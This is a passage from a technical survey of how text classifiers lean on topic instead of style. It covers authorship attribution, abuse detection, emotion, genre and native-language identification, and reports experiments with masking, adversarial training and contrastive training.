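| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 97.4% | 50.6% | 97.3% | 49.9% |
| SVM | 98.9% | 67.4% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| SVM, rarer words replaced by asterisks | 97.4% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 94.5% |
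| Neural network trained to ignore fandom | – | – | 90.8% | 86.9% |

The naive Bayes classifier fell from a perfect score to 44.6%. A classifier that used only the fandom would get every swapped text wrong and score 0%, so 44.6% implies that the author's habits still outweighed the fandom in many cases. Bischoff and colleagues describe scores like this as near random, but such a score doesn't mean the same thing as 50% in the Bible study. The 44.6% is an average over about ten pairs of authors, and accuracy varied widely between pairs.

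Trigrams contain information about the author. When each author's training texts were split equally between the two fandoms, all three trigram classifiers scored above 95%. They relied on the fandom when it reliably predicted the author in the training data.

In the second version, ten of the 610 chunks came from the other fandom, and the SVM lost 15 points under swapping instead of 31. The SVM also had three times as much text to learn from, which may account for some of the improvement. The naive Bayes and random forest classifiers barely benefited. Earlier work on BERT had likewise found that a few counterexamples help some models much more than others.

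The neural network in the last row has one part that learns to predict the author from an embedding and another that learns to predict the fandom. Training adjusts the embedding to help the first part and hinder the second. This method needs some text by each author in both fandoms, so the researchers could not use it in the first version. Swapping lowered its score by 3.9 points, but it started from a lower score, and the SVM with asterisks, a much simpler method, did better on both tests.

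### Separating topic errors from other errors

A classifier may attribute a text to the wrong author because of the text's topic or because the authors write alike. In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) designed an experiment that helps to distinguish these causes. They divided twelve *Guardian* writers into two groups of six. The training set contains only articles on one topic, such as politics, from the first group, and only articles on another, such as society, from the second. The test set swaps the topics.

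Suppose a writer in the first group wrote a test article on society. A classifier that relies on topic will attribute it to someone in the second group, whose training articles were about society. The researchers call this a cross-group error. If the classifier picks the wrong writer within the first group, topic is unlikely to be the reason.

Some cross-group errors would happen anyway. Each writer has five colleagues in the same group and six rivals in the other, so mistakes unrelated to topic should produce about six cross-group errors for every five same-group errors. Subtracting that number gives a rough estimate of the errors that topic caused, shown in the last column:

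| Evidence the classifier used | Correct | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors | Cross-group errors beyond the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 stylistic measures | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 2.4 |
| Stylistic measures and sequences of grammatical tags | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% | 2.0 |
| Character sequences | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 15.0 |
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 20.1 |
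| BERT with only its final layer trained | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 23.1 |
| BERT, a separate model for each writer | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 30.4 |
| RoBERTa, a separate model for each writer | 57.8% | 7.1% | 35.1% | 26.6 |

The stylistic measures and the word sequences were about equally accurate, but their errors had different causes, which accuracy alone would not have shown. The stylistic measures were hardly affected by topic but were too crude to separate all twelve writers. The word sequences separated writers well within a group, and most of their errors came from topic.

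On a conventional test, where the test topics are new to all the writers, a version of BERT with a separate model for each writer scored 71.1%, and a linear classifier that used only sequences of grammatical tags scored 71.0%. But on the topic confusion task, BERT's cross-group error was 39.6%, while the linear classifier's was 16.6%.

Altakrori and colleagues conclude that BERT and RoBERTa do poorly on this task. Their result is weaker evidence about pretrained models in general, because each writer had only about ten training articles and one of the two methods left BERT's pretrained layers unchanged. Liu and colleagues trained every layer of RoBERTa on far more text, and at high overlap it learned to distinguish translations by style. The two groups agree that a pretrained model will use topic if topic predicts the label in training.

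### Topics that no single word names

The same problem that arises with whole subjects, such as fandoms and newspaper sections, can arise within a single collection of reviews if people mention one aspect of a restaurant or film mostly when praising it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) call such an aspect a concept in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. For example, "salsa", "burgers" and "Thai steak" all express the concept of food. If most training reviews that mention food are positive, a classifier may lean towards a positive label for a review containing "Thai steak", even if that phrase never appeared in training.

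Their measure of bias compares four accuracies:

Bias = (*A*₊ with concept − *A*₊ without) − (*A*₋ with concept − *A*₋ without)

where *A*₊ is accuracy on positive reviews and *A*₋ accuracy on negative ones. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of positive reviews that mention music and 90% of those that don't, but on 85% and 92% of the negative ones. The bias is 5 − (−7) = 12 points towards praise. Overall accuracy would barely reveal it, because the gain on positive reviews offsets most of the loss on negative ones.

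Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on ordinary reviews and then on a filtered set. Among the reviews that mentioned a concept, they kept only those with the more common sentiment. For restaurant and shoe reviews, which have five ratings, they averaged the bias over all pairs of ratings.

| Reviews | Concept | What the filter kept | Bias, original data | Bias, filtered data |
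|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (CeBaB) | food | positive | −0.7 | 14.9 |
| Restaurants (CeBaB) | service | positive | −0.3 | 13.1 |
| Restaurants (CeBaB) | ambiance | positive | −0.9 | 7.0 |
| Shoes (Amazon) | colour | positive | 1.4 | 15.0 |
| Local businesses (Yelp) | service | negative | 2.4 | −3.9 |
| Films (IMDb) | music | positive | 12.1 | 8.3 |

In most cases the bias moved in the direction of the filter. This shift is better evidence of a shortcut than any single bias value, since a classifier could show some bias just because people who mention music express their opinions more plainly. Music was an exception, as its bias fell after filtering.

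The researchers then tried to remove the bias by masking the ten words most closely associated with each concept. The bias fell from 12.1 to 8.3 for music but rose from 1.4 to 5.9 for shoe colour. They conclude, reasonably, that the classifier had learned more than a link to a few words, although ten words are a small part of the vocabulary of music and the classifier may have used others. It worked better to have ChatGPT add a remark about the concept to reviews with the rarer sentiment, such as a sentence about a limited café menu in a complaint about a zoo. This reduced the average size of the bias over eight concepts from 4.9 to 2.7 points without reducing accuracy overall.

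Examples in a prompt had a weaker effect than training data. GPT-3.5 was given eight example reviews before the one it had to classify. When every example that mentioned food was positive, the model's bias for food in restaurant reviews was 3.2, compared with 0.7 when the examples were balanced.

Later researchers have used the restaurant reviews to create shortcuts in larger models on purpose. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B on reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating and all other reviews had low ones. Each prompt also listed the concepts in the review, which made the link easier to learn. The model lost accuracy when the test reversed the link. Most of this loss disappeared when every training prompt, but no test prompt, told the model to rate reviews that mention ambiance more highly. Wichers and colleagues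 suggest that training puts less pressure on a model to adopt a behavior as its default when the instructions already ask for it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied a similar design to seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that training a model to be consistent with its own answers had no systematic effect on the shortcut.

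### What control costs

These experiments depend on texts that are hard to find. Few works exist in as many versions as the Bible. From 5.8 million stories, Bischoff and colleagues could have drawn more than a billion problems that paired two authors from different fandoms, but only 93,238 in which both authors had written enough in both fandoms. Writers who meet that requirement are unusually prolific and may not be typical. Altakrori and colleagues had to collect extra articles so that every writer covered every topic.

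Researchers can also commission the texts. Wang describes a 2009 study by Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues in which 21 students each wrote on six topics in six genres. A classifier trained on five topics identified the writer of a text on the sixth 94% of the time, and when trained on five genres and tested on the sixth, it was right 82% of the time. The design separates the effects of topic and genre cleanly, but texts that students write on assigned subjects are very different from anonymous letters or online reviews.

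Less controlled tests may not measure what their names suggest. Wang also reports an audit of a public authorship benchmark labelled "cross-topic", in which a model that used only content words reached an AUC of about 0.95. The auditors rebuilt the test to limit topic similarity between training and test texts. The content-only model's overall score on the benchmark then fell from 0.874 to 0.852, a significant but small drop, so the model could still infer a good deal about authorship from topic.

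A full swap exaggerates the danger for many uses, because the link between author and topic seldom reverses completely. Bischoff and colleagues also trained their classifiers on two authors who had both written in the same two fandoms, then tested them on the pair's writing in a third fandom. The naive Bayes classifier, which had fallen to 44.6% under swapping, scored 91.7%, and the SVM scored 92.6%. Variety in the training texts may explain much of the difference. In a 2014 study that Wang describes, Sapkota and colleagues trained classifiers on four documents per author, either all on one topic or on several. On new topics, the classifiers trained on several topics did better in all 24 comparisons.

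## Abuse, emotion and genre classifiers on unfamiliar topics

In most datasets, nobody controls how strongly topic predicts the label, so the link depends on how the collectors found their texts. Researchers have studied the consequences for detecting abuse, naming emotions, recognizing genres and identifying a writer's native language. Classifiers for all four tasks usually do worse on unfamiliar topics, but reliance on topic words is only one possible cause.

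### How "football" came to predict abuse

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample would contain very few abusive tweets, so people building datasets look for more abuse. Some supplement a random sample with, for example, posts by users a site has blocked for personal attacks. Others search for subjects that attract abuse, which can tie the label to those subjects.

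Wiegand and colleagues ran FastText, a simple word-based classifier, on six datasets. They also used a list of abusive words to estimate how much of the abuse in each was explicit.

| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts containing a listed word | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Random, with abuse added | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Tweets, 2018 | Random, with abuse added | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Mixed sources, 2010 | Random, with abuse added | 64.7% | 83.3 |
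| Mixed sources, 2012 | By subject | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Tweets, 2016 | By subject | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Facebook posts, 2018 | By subject | 32.7% | 70.4 |

F1 mostly falls as explicit abuse becomes rarer, perhaps because sarcasm and stereotypes are harder to detect than insults. The 2016 tweets are the exception. Many of them discuss whether women should commentate on football. The words "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" occur almost only in the abusive tweets and are among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in that dataset. In the 2018 tweets, the top ten are insults, swear words and slurs.

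The researchers then gave a classifier trained on the 2016 tweets 500 new tweets that mentioned football and sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were. This is stronger evidence that the classifier relies on topic than a fall in accuracy would be, because the new tweets were on the same topic but mostly not abusive. The researchers report no figure for harmless tweets on other subjects, so some of the errors may come from a general tendency to predict abuse.

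Deleting 25 topic words from the 2016 dataset, about 0.2% of its vocabulary, lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting instead the 17 search terms that the collectors had used lowered it to 76.3. A classifier could also do well by recognizing particular writers, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain words like "football", since few of them will be abusive. Collecting more texts on every topic may be less useful. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, sorted Wikipedia comments by topic and found they could discard more than half of the dataset without affecting results on that dataset or others.

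Newer language models still have this problem. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) describes a classifier that tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful. The classifier also rated a sentence calling people stupid as more likely to be hateful when it named a group (0.53 to 0.69) than when it said "they" (0.41). The second result is less worrying, because an insult is more clearly hate speech when it targets an ethnic or religious group than when it targets nobody in particular.

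### What a lower score on new data can mean

Wiegand and colleagues also tested each classifier on the other datasets. The one trained on the 2016 tweets scored between 53.0 and 61.7, compared with 80.5 on its own data. Classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments and the 2018 tweets scored about 85 on each other's data. The researchers conclude that bias in the 2016 dataset had inflated the score of 80.5.

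The football test supports that conclusion, but the lower scores alone would not establish it, because datasets differ in more than topic. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes such drops in score partly to links between words and labels, and partly to collectors' differing definitions of hate speech.

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew both random and topic-based samples from each of two comment collections. For Wikipedia comments, F1 on abusive posts was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-based ones. For comments from the platform Civil Comments, it was 33.7 and 28.9. The choice of collection affected the scores more than the sampling method did. Topic-based sampling lowered the scores in both collections, so it doesn't always inflate them as it did for the 2016 tweets. Razo and Kübler tested each classifier on the same kind of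 sample it had trained on, so their scores don't measure how well it would do on new topics.

A new dataset may also just be harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, distinguish two ways of measuring a loss when a classifier trained on source *S* moves to target *T*:

source drop = score(train *S*, test *S*) − score(train *S*, test *T*)

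target drop = score(train *T*, test *T*) − score(train *S*, test *T*)

Suppose a classifier scores 90 on its own kind of data and 75 on a new kind, a source drop of 15. If a classifier trained on the new kind would score 80 there, the target drop is 5, and most of the loss comes from the difficulty of the new data. If it would score 70, the target drop is −5, and the original classifier is the better choice for the new data. Calderon and colleagues examined more than 14,000 such shifts between kinds of data and found that a harder target often explained a large source drop.

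Applying the two measures to the classifier trained on the 2016 tweets gives different pictures for different targets:

| Tested on | Score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 55.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Wikipedia comments | 61.2 | 19.3 | 27.0 |

The Facebook posts are harder for any classifier, which accounts for about ten points of that source drop. The Wikipedia comments are easier, so the source drop on them understates how much the classifier failed to learn.

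A large drop in a classifier's performance on the target data can have causes other than topic words. Most abuse in the Wikipedia comments contains an openly abusive word, while most abuse in the 2016 tweets doesn't. A classifier trained on those tweets has fewer examples of open insults to learn from, so it might miss them on Wikipedia even if it gave no weight to words about football.

### Leaving one topic out

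Emotion datasets get topic bias in another way. To build one called ISEAR, researchers named an emotion and asked people to describe an event that had made them feel it. People tend to recall important events, so many of the descriptions of sadness are about death.

Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, used BERTopic to group the texts in each of several datasets by the similarity of their embeddings. They named each group's topic based on its ten most typical words. One dataset, ISEAR, had ten topics, including love, exams, death and alcohol. Death was associated with sadness, accidents with fear, and alcohol with disgust. BERTopic assigned no topic to about a third of the ISEAR texts.

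The researchers then trained RoBERTa repeatedly, each time leaving out one topic, and tested it on both the missing topic and the others. The table shows average F1:

| Dataset | Topics in the training data | Topic left out of training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR, descriptions of events | 68 | 59 | 9 |
| enISEAR, similar descriptions collected online | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| crowd-enVENT, similar descriptions collected online | 55 | 51 | 4 |
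| Fairy tales | 85 | 84 | 1 |
| Tweets | 47 | 46 | 1 |

Each topic is left out in turn, so differences in difficulty between topics should largely cancel out. The nine-point loss could still have causes other than reliance on topic words. When the researchers left out texts about death, the ISEAR classifier also did much worse on all the other topics, probably because this removed many of the examples of sadness. Some of the loss may therefore come from having too few examples of an emotion.

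A classifier trained without texts about death labelled the ISEAR text "When one of my closest friends died unexpectantly" as joy. Wegge and Klinger suspect that "friends" misled it, because the topic of love was associated with joy. If so, the classifier relied on a topic word, but the correct label also depends on content, since the sentence has no tone marker and a reader infers sadness from the death itself. A classifier that ignored all content would have no basis for choosing a label. In "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral", by contrast, a classifier that predicts sadness because of "funeral" may miss the writer's pride.

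Emotion classifiers can also fail when familiar tone markers are missing. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, on texts that convey an emotion through a situation, without emotion keywords. The classifier named the right emotion in 5.2% of these texts, below the 14.3% expected from guessing among the seven options, compared with 82.5% of texts with such keywords. It rated the keyword-free texts as more emotional than matched neutral ones, but it favoured disgust for most of the emotions. If people describe their feelings less directly when writing about a new topic, accuracy could fall sharply even for a classifier that relied only on tone markers.

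### Two training sets, one test

Testing a classifier on the same texts throughout rules out harder texts as the reason it does worse on unfamiliar topics. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, did this for genre, meaning a text's purpose and form. They combined opinion articles, questions and answers, news reports, personal blogs, encyclopedia entries and product reviews, and treated each source as a genre. They scored every text on 25 topics using a topic model, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together.

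For a topic such as sport, the test set contained 300 texts of each genre that scored high on sport. One training set contained other texts that scored high on sport, and a second contained texts that scored lowest. Both had the same number of texts in every genre. The researchers removed numbers and punctuation, which might have identified the source, and used only 1,000 characters from each text. The table shows RoBERTa's average F1 over all 25 topics:

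| Training texts per genre | On the test topic | Off the test topic | Off topic, plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |

With 1,000 texts per genre, training classifiers on topics other than the test topic lowered their scores by 16 points on average. The drop was 2 points for geography and 33 for one of two politics topics.

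The comparison still doesn't isolate topic words. Sports reporters have their own ways of writing, which rarely appear in off-topic training data. The on-topic score may also be too high. Within entertainment, product reviews are often about albums, while encyclopedia entries are often about musicians, so a classifier trained on topic could use those narrower subjects to tell the genres apart.

The synthetic texts give a clue to the cause. Roussinov and Sharoff trained a separate text generator for each genre, using the language model T5 and only the off-topic texts. Each generator learned to turn ten keywords into a text of its genre. They then gave every generator keywords from test texts, without using the genre labels of those texts. Keywords from an album review produced a supposed encyclopedia entry, a forum question and an opinion piece as well as a review. Many of these texts made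 little sense, but they put the same topic vocabulary into every genre.

For sport, F1 rose from 65.9 to 79.3, recovering nearly half of the loss. Synthetic texts written from random off-topic keywords did not help. The generators had learned each genre from off-topic texts, so they could add sports vocabulary but probably little about how sports reporters write. The improvement suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary, or a misleading link between vocabulary and genre, caused part of the loss. On average, the synthetic texts recovered only 3 of the 16 points lost, and for business they lowered F1 from 93.8 to 88.5.

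The problem persisted in the large language models of 2024. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) showed models five examples of each of two genres and asked them to classify new texts. The last column gives the results when the prompt included detailed instructions to judge style, structure and purpose and to ignore topic.

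| Model | On-topic examples | Off-topic examples | Off-topic examples, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |

The basic prompt did not describe the two classes, so the models had to work out the difference from ten examples. If the examples of one class were mostly about music and those of the other about software, topic was a reasonable guess. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the classes were genres raised its accuracy to 81.6%, almost as high as the detailed instructions did. The same hint raised GPT-4o's accuracy only to 70.0%, so misunderstanding the task explains less of its loss in accuracy.

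### Country names and native language

People who write in a second language often leave traces of their first, for instance in how they use prepositions and articles. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, trained a Bi-LSTM to identify the native language of Reddit users writing in English. With ten languages, guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier was right 52.5% of the time on posts from forums about Europe, where the training posts came from, and 25.7% on posts from other forums.

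The words most typical of each group in the training posts were largely geographical or political. They included "finland", "helsinki", "sauna" and "nokia" for Finnish speakers, and "paris" and "macron" for French speakers. Hiding the 20 most typical words for each language in the test posts lowered accuracy to 32.8% on the European forums and 21.0% on the others. The gap between the two kinds of forum shrank from 27 points to 12. These words therefore seem to account for more than half of the gap, but the classifier had never trained on posts with hidden words, and that alone may have lowered its accuracy. The remaining gap could come from other topic words or from differences in how people write on other forums.

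### Training a model to discard topic

To reduce this reliance, Kumar and colleagues used adversarial training, as Bischoff and colleagues did to train a neural network to ignore fandom. To measure topic, they first computed how over-represented each word was among each language's speakers. They then multiplied the resulting probabilities for all the words in a post to get its topic profile *t*, ten numbers that add up to 1. A post full of words like "helsinki" and "sauna" has a mostly Finnish profile, whoever wrote it.

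The system has an encoder *h*, which turns a post into an embedding, a classifier *c*, which predicts the native language, and an adversary *a*, which predicts the topic profile. Training has four steps:

1. Train the encoder and classifier to predict the native language. The embedding now contains a good deal of topic information.
2. Freeze the encoder and train an adversary to recover the topic profile from the embedding.
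3. Freeze the adversary. Train the encoder and classifier to predict the native language while also making the adversary's output uniform, with 0.1 for every language.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with a new adversary each time. During step 3, keep switching at random among all the adversaries trained so far.

Step 3 minimizes the sum of two errors:

*L* = CE(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) + CE(*a*(*h*(*x*)), *U*)

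Here *y* is the correct language, *U* is the uniform profile, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss. With two topics, if the adversary outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the second term is −½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) ≈ 1.20. The term falls to 0.69, its lowest possible value, when the adversary outputs 0.5 and 0.5. The encoder can reach that value by removing the information the adversary was using.

Step 4 uses many adversaries because a single one didn't work. After step 3, the single adversary's output was uniform, but with further training it could recover the topics again because the encoder had kept the information in a different form. Having many adversaries makes it harder for the encoder to do this.

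The researchers also tested the method on essays by applicants to American universities, leaving out one of eight essay questions at a time. The applicants spoke eleven different native languages.

| Training | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Adversarial, four steps | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
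| Gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |

On the essays, adversarial training improved accuracy on new questions by two points with almost no downside. On Reddit, it did worse than ordinary training even on the unfamiliar forums, where it should have helped. It did reduce reliance on the typical words, since hiding them lowered accuracy on the European forums by 10 points instead of 20. But those words were also useful on other forums, presumably because Finns mention Finland when discussing other subjects too. Hiding them there had lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by nearly five points.

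The definition of topic may also have contributed to the loss. A topic profile is a guess at the writer's native language, based on vocabulary. If Finnish speakers overuse an ordinary English word because of their first language, that word counts towards the profile, so training discourages the encoder from keeping a real sign of Finnish.

Gradient reversal is a simpler form of adversarial training. It trains the classifier and adversary together and reverses the adversary's correction before it reaches the encoder, which makes the encoder less useful for predicting topic. It failed here, but Wegge and Klinger had more success with it on emotions. For ISEAR, F1 on missing topics rose from 59 to 65, and the classifier correctly labelled the text about the friend's death as sadness. For tweets, F1 fell from 46 to 23. Wegge and Klinger suggest that the tweet classifier had relied so heavily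 on topic that too little other evidence remained. Replacing typical topic words with dots didn't help on ISEAR and lowered F1 on enISEAR from 69 to 54, which suggests the replaced words included genuine evidence of emotion.

### Misleading clues in larger models

Large language models are much better at identifying a writer's native language, but misleading content can still determine their answers. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, gave models 440 essays by native speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. They added a signature with a name and address from the wrong country to some essays, and a stereotype, such as a remark about drinking espresso at the bar, to others. The prompt told the models to ignore such clues.

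| F1 | Original essay | Misleading signature | Misleading stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.5 | 24.6 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, names and places hidden | 96.4 | 95.6 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, several specialized prompts | 73.7 | 73.2 | 73.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.9 | 23.0 | 20.1 |

Adding a clue leaves the rest of the essay, including its topic and style, unchanged, so these losses show that the models relied on the clues when they were present. Uluslu and colleagues also argue that similar clues explain the high scores on the original essays. Their results give only limited support for this, because hiding names and places in those essays hardly changed Llama's score, though other cultural references may still have helped.

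In the third row, the model lists errors of grammar, word choice and idiom in response to separate prompts, then answers a final prompt using those lists but not the essay. With this method, the added clues had almost no effect, but F1 on the original essays fell by 23 points. Some of that drop may come from removing cultural clues, but some must come from losing linguistic evidence that the lists left out, especially for fluent writers who make few errors.

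## Authorship models with topic words masked or controlled

To keep authorship models from relying on topic, some researchers mask the words that reveal it before giving the text to the model. Others leave the text unchanged and choose training examples in which the topic doesn't indicate the author. Both methods leave plenty for a model to learn from, but neither removes topic completely.

### Hiding content words

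To mask a text, a program labels each word with its part of speech and replaces the chosen classes of word with a placeholder. It can also replace every word with the name of its class. The baseball sentence used earlier comes out like this:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | We had a lovely afternoon at the baseball |
| Nouns masked | We had a lovely □ at the □ |
| All content words masked | We □ a □ □ at the □ |
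| Parts of speech only | pronoun, verb, article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, noun |

As noted earlier, removing every content word also removes tone markers such as "lovely".

In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) trained versions of a neural network called LUAR on ordinary text and on both kinds of masked text. LUAR turns a batch of someone's writing into an embedding, and batches by the same author should have similar embeddings. The researchers used Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and tested every version on unmasked text. Each query consisted of 16 consecutive comments, reviews or paragraphs by one author, and the network had to find more of that author's work in a large collection. A query scores 1 if the network ranks the right author first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and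 the average over all queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

Masking the nouns barely changed the score, and in some tests it helped. Masking all the content words hid nearly half of the training text but usually lowered the score only a little. The network trained on fan fiction scored higher with nouns masked on all three kinds of test text. It did better still on Reddit and fan fiction when the researchers masked only proper nouns. These make up about 35% of the nouns in fan fiction and about 20% in the other two collections, and many are presumably the names of characters and places.

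A network can therefore learn to identify authors with little access to content words. But this doesn't show that the ordinary version of LUAR ignored them, since a network trained on unmasked text can use whatever helps. To test that version, Wang and colleagues removed style instead of content words. They paraphrased each query with a program, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, and discarded the half of each query with the least accurate paraphrases. For comparison, they ran the same test on SBERT, a model trained to represent meaning.

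| MRR | LUAR, original | LUAR, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

LUAR lost about nine tenths of its score on Reddit and Amazon when the texts were paraphrased. Paraphrasing preserves most of the topic, so LUAR should have kept much more of its score if it relied mainly on topic. It kept more on fan fiction, perhaps because paraphrasing leaves characters' names in place.

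The same network uses topic when topic is enough to identify the author. Wang's survey describes an experiment by Malik and Awan (2026) in which a language model heavily rewrote texts before LUAR attributed them to authors. LUAR's accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points on blogs but did not fall on a collection of Reuters news stories, in which each journalist covers a fixed subject.

### Which words identify an author

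The effect of masking depends on which words are masked. In a 2018 study by Sundararajan and Woodard that Wang describes, a model based on character sequences attributed *Guardian* articles on topics new to it with 70.4% accuracy on ordinary text, 69.1% with every common noun masked, and 80.3% with only the proper nouns masked. On texts from a single source, the film site IMDb, masking the common nouns lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 50.5%. Proper nouns look like the safest words to mask. Common nouns are of little use as evidence unless writers stick to their subjects.

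Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared content words and function words directly in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. For each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells, they trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next word, using about 643,000 words and word pieces of that author's prose. They then gave all eight models a book left out of the training data and attributed it to the author whose model predicted it best. This method made no mistakes in ten rounds with different books and extracts.

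They repeated the experiment on altered texts and counted the authors whose own model predicted their books reliably better than it predicted other people's:

| What the text contained | Authors reliably distinguished |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8 of 8 |
| Content words, with a placeholder for each function word | 6 of 8 |
| Function words, with a placeholder for each content word | 5 of 8 |
| Part-of-speech tags only | 3 of 8 |

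Function words alone were enough for five authors. The overall difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant, and there are two other reasons not to read much into it. First, a novelist's content words include the names of characters who return in later books. Second, masked text is easier to predict because so many words are replaced by the same placeholder. The researchers trained each model until its error fell to a fixed level, so a model could reach that level on masked text after learning less about its author. The experiment does show that both classes of word carry some evidence of authorship and that grammar alone carries less.

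Content words can do even better on a flawed benchmark. Sawatphol and colleagues (2024), who audited the "cross-topic" benchmark discussed earlier, got an AUC of about 0.95 on it from content words alone, even on samples they had controlled for topic. Wang treats such a score as a reason to look for topic shortcuts, not as proof of them, because content words also reflect a writer's preferences. For example, writers differ in whether they call something they like "great", "good" or "terrific", and they can make that choice on any topic, whereas they can choose between "cat" and its synonyms only when writing about cats. Masking every content word removes both the topic-specific words and the ones that show a writer's preferences across topics.

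### Function words that change with the topic

Masking topic words is not a complete solution, because some of the words left over also vary with topic. Mosteller and Wallace already suspected this of pronouns and auxiliary verbs. Mikros and Argiri (2007), whose study Wang describes, tested it on Greek newspaper articles by two authors who both wrote about culture and politics. Four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic, as did several other traditional measures of style, including vocabulary richness.

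Sentence length was unreliable in a less obvious way. It showed no overall difference between the two topics, but the author who wrote longer sentences on culture wrote shorter ones on politics. Suppose one writer averages 22 words per sentence on culture and 18 on politics, and the other does the reverse. Each topic then averages 20 words, but a classifier trained to tell the writers apart by sentence length in the culture articles would attribute the politics articles to the wrong writer.

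Mikros and Argiri then kept only 22 measures that seemed neutral. With these, a classifier's accuracy at recognizing the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, about what guessing would give, but its accuracy at recognizing the author fell only from 96% to 93%. At least for these two writers, the classifier could recognize the author almost as well with nearly all the evidence of topic removed. But Mikros and Argiri had to select the measures one by one, and a word that is neutral between culture and politics may not be neutral between sport and finance. Wang concludes that researchers have to check that a class of words is neutral in the texts they are studying.

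Genre can matter more than subject. In an early study by Baayen and colleagues (1996), also described by Wang, the strongest patterns among common words separated genres, and only a weaker pattern separated authors. One author's literary criticism differed from his crime fiction, while crime novels by different people resembled each other. Another study examined nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Classifiers using function words and characters worked well within either variety, but those trained on the classical texts did little better than guessing on the vernacular ones.

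Function words distinguish people when the kind of text stays the same. Baayen and colleagues (2002) studied eight Dutch students who each wrote nine texts on set topics in three genres. They compared the students two at a time on matching texts and identified the right student 81.5% of the time with 60 function words, and 88.1% of the time with 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

### Training on pairs that share a topic

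Instead of choosing words by hand, researchers can let a neural network work out which features distinguish authors. The usual method is contrastive training, which needs no labels for style, only the authors' names. Each training example contains an anchor text *A*, another text *P* by the same author, and a text *N* by someone else. The network turns all three into embeddings, and training reduces the loss

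*L* = max(0, *d*(*A*, *P*) − *d*(*A*, *N*) + *m*)

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a margin. With a margin of 0.5, if *P* is at a distance of 0.4 from the anchor and *N* at 0.7, the loss is 0.2. Training then moves *P* closer or *N* further away, until *N* is at least 0.5 further from the anchor than *P* is.

If *N* comes from a randomly chosen author, it is usually about something else, so the network can separate it from the anchor by topic alone. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, controlled for this by varying the source of *N*. They built 210,000 training examples from posts in 100 Reddit forums. Every version of the experiment used the same anchors and matching texts, but *N* came from a random author, another author in the same forum, or another author in the same conversation, depending on the version.

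They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each version, using either triplets like those above or separate pairs, and the results were similar. The table gives the AUC for the networks trained on pairs. Here the AUC is the chance that two texts by the same author get a higher similarity score than two texts by different authors.

| Different-author pairs in training | Tested on random pairs | Tested on pairs from the same forum | Tested on pairs from the same conversation |
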